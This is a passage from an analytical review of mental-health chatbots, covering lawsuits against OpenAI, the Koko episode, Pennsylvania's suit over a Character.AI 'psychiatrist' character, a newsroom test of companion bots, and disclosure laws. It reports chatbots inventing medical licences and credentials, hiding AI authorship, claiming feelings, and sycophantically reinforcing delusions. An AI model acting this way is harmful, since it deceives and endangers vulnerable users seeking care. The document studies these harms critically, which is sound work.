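The general papers most often mention breaches of privacy, false information, bias and sycophancy. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how often most of these problems occur or how badly they affect people. Tests of mental health support show that chatbots sometimes respond inappropriately to messages about a crisis, but no patient read the responses. A real user might ignore a bad response, but a real conversation might also go worse than the test, because the tests usually start a fresh chat and chatbots' replies can deteriorate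 as a conversation gets longer.

The evidence is strongest for the loss of mental skills. In experiments, people did worse on later tasks after delegating their thinking to a chatbot. There is almost no evidence on psychosis beyond theory. One proposed mechanism is a loop in which a chatbot agrees with a delusion, the user becomes more certain and writes more about it, and the chatbot adapts to what the user has written.

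Some harms appear only when a company withdraws its product. Banks and colleagues interviewed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, after it shut down. The users described the loss as similar to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. A health service that encourages patients to confide in a chatbot should therefore plan for the end of the chatbot's contract.

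The review is a limited guide to risk because Diel and colleagues deliberately left out research on benefits, included preprints and did not assess the papers' quality. Their search also ended before the trial by Kirk and colleagues came out, so the experimental evidence on attachment is now somewhat better than they describe.

### Two lawsuits as case reports

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance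 lands him in the hospital* (2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 4o and reports the allegation that it downplayed his symptoms.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. If so, ChatGPT may have given a wrong answer in a manner that Winters had reason to trust. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, but that doesn't settle whether the replies were wrong or whether Winters relied on them.

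The other case, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, is a suit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that a crisis followed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder, possibly the same plaintiff, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI's general policy, published in October 2025, is to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care.

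All of these reports describe allegations that no court had tested when the reports appeared. Like a doctor's report of an unusual reaction to a drug, they are still useful because they suggest how an injury could happen. Winters's suit alleges that he described symptoms, the chatbot made light of them, he waited, and the clot became life-threatening. Investigators can check this sequence against saved conversations, which could show what he typed and read, and hospital records, which could show how long he delayed.

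We can't tell from court cases how often this happens. Suppose one in 2,000 chatbot users has a pulmonary embolism each year. Among a billion users, that would be 500,000 people, many of whom would probably have asked a chatbot about their breathlessness or chest pain. Some may have gone to hospital because of the answer, but they have no reason to sue. We can't calculate a risk from the one person who went to court without knowing how many others the chatbot helped, misled or left unaffected.

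The cause is also hard to establish in a single case. People delayed going to hospital long before chatbots existed, and Winters might have waited anyway. A civil court can decide that the advice more likely than not contributed to his injury, but its verdict would not show how often other users are harmed. A third suit may offer a more direct link. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. If that schedule exists, experts can compare it with the doses she took before she died.

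ICT Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes a review of 71 news articles that covered 36 cases, so counting articles would roughly double the apparent number of injuries. Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) reports that a search of thousands of patients' health records found cases where chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders. Health records are a better source than news articles because they include patients whom no journalist would write about, but they include chatbot use only if the subject came up and a clinician wrote it down.

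### People with no other care

The main counterargument is that many users would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Someone panicking at three in the morning, for example, may have no other help available. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health, though the American surveys questioned only people who already used chatbots.

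Short experiments on loneliness partly support this argument. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, texting every day with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The peers had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage. A chatbot therefore seems better than being alone, at least for a while, but may be a poor substitute for a person who is available.

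The argument that patients lack other care is much weaker for emergencies. Winters eventually reached a hospital, and his complaint is that ChatGPT kept him away for too long. A chatbot that comforts people who can't get an appointment can also tell them when to call an ambulance, so the argument doesn't justify discouraging them from using the care they have.

There is even less evidence on whether chatbots displace professional care than on whether they displace friends. Research at psychotherapy clinics misses people who gave up on therapy because of a chatbot. In the London trial of Wysa, a small randomised comparison, patients with and without the chatbot attended about the same number of NHS therapy sessions. This is no sign of displacement, but all of these patients were already on a waiting list for therapy, so the trial didn't test whether chatbots keep people from seeking it.

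## Chatbots that pass as human or as licensed clinicians

People need to know what they are talking to so they can decide whether to rely on a chatbot or look for other care. Critics use the word "deception" for at least four practices.

| Practice | Example | What the user may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the machine | A chatbot's message arrives under a volunteer's name | A person wrote this |
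| Claiming a licence | "I'm licensed in Pennsylvania" | A regulator has checked this adviser's training |
| Claiming to feel | "I was worried about you last night" | The software has feelings about me |
| Sounding caring while openly a machine | "That sounds exhausting", next to a label reading "AI" | Perhaps nothing |

Researchers know most about hidden authorship because they have run experiments with false labels. Investigators and journalists have recorded false licence claims word for word, but their tests don't show how many users believed the claims. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots claimed emotions, but they also differed from the colder versions in other ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of such claims. Researchers have much less evidence on whether people who know they are using a chatbot think it cares.

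### Koko and hidden authorship

Koko, an American mental health non-profit, ran a service on the chat platform Discord where people described a problem anonymously and other users wrote back. It briefly let these helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Robert Morris, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He wrote that recipients rated messages composed with AI significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But he said Koko had withdrawn the feature because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

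Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris denied this, writing that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. According to Insider, Morris also said that the "people" who learned about the machine were Koko's own team, not unwitting users.

"Opt-in" most clearly describes the helpers, who chose whether to use an AI draft. The people receiving the messages had more at stake, and it is unclear from Morris's posts what each of them had read before giving a rating. High ratings from people who knew about the AI would show that disclosure did little damage, while high ratings from people who didn't know would show how well concealed AI writing can do. Morris gave no separate scores for the two groups, so the episode is much weaker evidence about disclosure than the experiments that randomly assigned labels.

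### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users can create characters for other people to talk to. The main evidence is one conversation, described in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He chose "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

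The chatbot character Emilie claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered in the United Kingdom as a specialist in psychiatry. The character's title and offer of an assessment came before any question about Pennsylvania, but it claimed to have a licence there only when the investigator asked. It also mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

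By 17 April, Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions. If each message counts as an interaction and a typical visitor sends 50, that is about 910 people. The total doesn't show how many were misled, since some may have been acting out a story and others may have been looking for help with depression.

#### The legal theory

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits anyone who isn't a doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise, or claiming that authority in any other way. The board's case rests mainly on what Emilie claimed to be. The board doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured for a court to stop unlawful practice under the act.

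Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, point out that the board doesn't allege Emilie's replies were clinically wrong. They believe this is the first time a state medical board has gone to court against an AI chatbot under a medical practice act. The board treats the company as the unlicensed practitioner and the chatbot as its means of practising. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says it wants a court order to stop the conduct immediately.

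#### The company's defence

Character Technologies responds that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. As the law firm Dechert summarises the argument, users told that a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

That would be a good defense against a fraud claim, because victims usually have to show that they relied on a lie. It is weaker here because the act forbids a false claim of authority whether or not anyone relies on it. The disclaimers could still help the company if the court decides that a character labelled as fiction no more claims to be a psychiatrist than an actor who plays one on television. But a television psychiatrist doesn't ask viewers about their own depression or offer to assess them.

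An Associated Press report in Newsday also raises the question of whether chatbots are covered by the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Emilie's case shows why the answer isn't obvious. The company says a user created the character, but the company's model made up the licence number during the conversation.

Even a clear victory for the board would not resolve the more common problem of chatbots that act like clinicians without claiming a licence. Amir and colleagues expect companies to stop their chatbots from claiming licences, since this is fairly easy to do and a board has now shown that it will sue. A chatbot could then ask the same questions about sadness and tiredness, suggest that the user may have depression and offer exercises without mentioning a qualification. The board would have to argue that the conversation itself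 was medical practice. This is especially difficult in mental health, where talking is often the treatment, and a chatbot user has no appointment, clinic or bill to separate treatment from ordinary conversation.

#### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but American law exempts governments enforcing health and safety rules, so the filing doesn't by itself end Pennsylvania's case. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general notified the bankruptcy court of their concerns about any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

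Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post about the notice, reports that the states want any buyer to remove such characters and stop making misleading claims about whether characters are human. The notice still described Pennsylvania's claims as allegations, which suggests the court had not ruled on them by mid-October.

Character Technologies announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the platform, including its AI models, and plans to keep it running. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character Technologies expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. If the court approves, an order that binds only Character Technologies may do little to change what the characters tell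 people, because the platform would have a new owner.

The sale also shows why a false licence matters even when the advice is harmless. Adult users' chat histories will pass to the buyer with the platform so that users can continue their conversations. A psychiatrist has a professional duty to keep a patient's disclosures confidential, and someone who told Emilie about their depression because it claimed to be a doctor may have wrongly assumed that the same duty applied.

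### False licence numbers on five other sites

In June 2026, a month after Pennsylvania sued, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. The newsroom used articles and message boards to identify ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter picked an existing doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. The reporter then gave it invented symptoms, asked for a diagnosis and asked about its credentials.

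Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances, so a chatbot can hold a medical conversation without inventing a licence.

Replika's character at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, so a user who did the same would know that the claim came from their own instruction. On Talkie, someone else had already created "Dr. Jenna", which the site listed as having more than 37,000 "connectors". The character suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as 12345. A newcomer to Talkie could more easily believe these claims.

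Kindroid told White that its model invents a licence number to fit the role, just as it would invent a patient's history, and can't look anything up in the state's register. This explanation is plausible, and it means the number is no evidence of a qualification. Companies could test for this before release by asking every doctor character for its licence.

White's test shows what these chatbots can be led to do, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead users. The reporter knew the answer was false and asked for it deliberately. To estimate how many users are misled, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations with doctor characters, a count of those in which the character claimed a licence, and interviews with the users about what they believed. Even if testers often get false claims, the rate in real conversations could be low because most users may never ask about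 credentials. That low rate could still understate the problem, because a user who sees the title "Doctor" may think there is no need to ask.

The companies again pointed to their disclaimers. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced the warnings get through to users, who often bring symptoms to a chatbot as they would to a search engine. Some of the sites put their warnings in the terms of service, which few people read.

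### What the laws forbid

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The word "ban" oversimplifies these laws, since some restrict what a chatbot does and others restrict what a company claims about it. The table gives the rules in three of the seven states and in Delaware, California and the European Union.

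| Law | What it forbids or requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions alone | Administrative uses, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy |
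| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or offer AI programmed to provide it | Self-help that stops short of professional care |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Companies may not advertise or present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | Supportive conversation without such a claim |
| Delaware, HB 191 | AI may not use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", hold a health care licence or practise medicine | Where conversation becomes medical practice |
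| California, AB 489 | AI may not use terms, in advertising or in operation, that falsely imply a health care licence or a licensed human behind the advice | Advice that implies neither |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Users known to be minors also get a reminder at least every three hours | Expressions of feeling by a chatbot that has disclosed this |
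| California, AB 3030 | Clinics must label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person | Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins | Cases where this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person |

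Emilie would probably have broken several of these rules. For example, the title "Doctor of psychiatry" could violate California's AB 489 even if nobody asked for a licence number. Without the title, the same conversation would be much harder to challenge in California or Tennessee than in Illinois, where the law also restricts the therapy itself.

None of the disclosure rules in the table would have clearly settled the Koko case. The European duty applies when people interact directly with an AI system, but Koko's recipients interacted with a helper who could send a machine's draft. California's AB 3030 covers written messages, but only those from health facilities and practices, and it exempts any that a licensed provider has reviewed. A doctor in California can therefore approve a chatbot's sympathetic reply and send it without disclosing that AI wrote it. The exemption makes sense if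 the purpose is to catch medical errors, but it doesn't help patients who take the sympathy as the doctor's own.

Legislators also disagree about what a disclaimer should achieve. California's SB 243 and the European Union rely on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Under New York's S7263A, chatbot operators would not escape liability by giving that notice. The provision is aimed at the kind of defence Character Technologies is using in Pennsylvania, though the bill doesn't apply to that case. The state senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026, and Dechert reported that it was awaiting action in the Assembly.

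Federal law could reach further. Cooley argues that a chatbot intended to diagnose or treat a disease may count as a medical device, and that the Food and Drug Administration judges intent by how a product works and how its maker promotes it, not just by a disclaimer. States have done most of the enforcement so far, but some of their laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy.

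### Whether "I understand how you feel" deceives

A chatbot that is identified as one and claims no clinical licence can still write, "I understand how you feel," and some researchers object to this too. PhillyVoice reports that a Brown University team studied chatbots used for mental health support and listed a false sense of empathy among the chatbots' ethical violations, along with reinforcing users' false beliefs.

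The argument for calling a labelled chatbot's empathy deceptive is that the label doesn't make its statements true. If software understands no feelings, a chatbot's claim to understand how a user feels is false, however clearly the company has labelled it as software. A label may also fail to change how people respond. Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, wanted privacy after only a few exchanges with it and asked him to leave the room.

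The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about robot pets in 2002. He held that lonely people can benefit greatly from such a pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that encouraging the delusion is wrong even if they enjoy it. Applied to chatbots, his argument would mean that patients take comfort from "I understand" because they are mistaken about what the chatbot is.

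Those who disagree argue that deception requires a false belief. Nobody thinks that a cash machine displaying "Sorry, we can't process your request" feels regret. People read such sentences as conventions, and a chatbot's users may do the same. They may also benefit from its words without believing that it feels anything. A frightened patient can learn from "it's natural to fear the worst" that the fear is common, which is true whoever writes it. Kreitmair's objection that a chatbot can't recognise a patient as a person would still stand, because it concerns poor care and doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

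The dispute depends largely on what users believe once they know they are talking to AI. The experiments with source labels partly support the second view, because people find the same words less empathic when they think AI wrote them. They seem to discount what they read because the label changes their beliefs.

Other evidence suggests that the discount is incomplete. Woebot's users knew that they were using an app, yet gave a high rating to the statement about mutual respect. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two thirds did not rule it out completely, but that includes anyone who chose more than the lowest point on a 100-point scale. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings. Still, the survey shows that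 some people who know a chatbot is a machine don't rule out that it can feel.

Beliefs can also change during a conversation. The student in Xu's diary study who felt less cared for after remembering Wysa's commercial motives had presumably known about them all along but hadn't been thinking of them. If that is common, users could understand an accurate notice at the start of a chat and still be little affected by it an hour later. California's repeated reminders for minors address this problem. So would a bill that Pennsylvania's senate passed in March 2026, which would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they aren't talking to a person.

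The wording also matters. "I was up all night worrying about you" describes something that did not happen and gives a lonely user a reason to feel responsible for the chatbot. "I understand how you feel" is more ambiguous, because it could mean only that the software has processed the message correctly. "Three weeks of headaches would wear anyone down" makes no claim about the speaker. A company that wanted to avoid the dispute could keep sentences like the third and remove those like the first two. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest it would lose little by doing so, since the AI label did the most damage to replies that emphasised shared feelings or caring.
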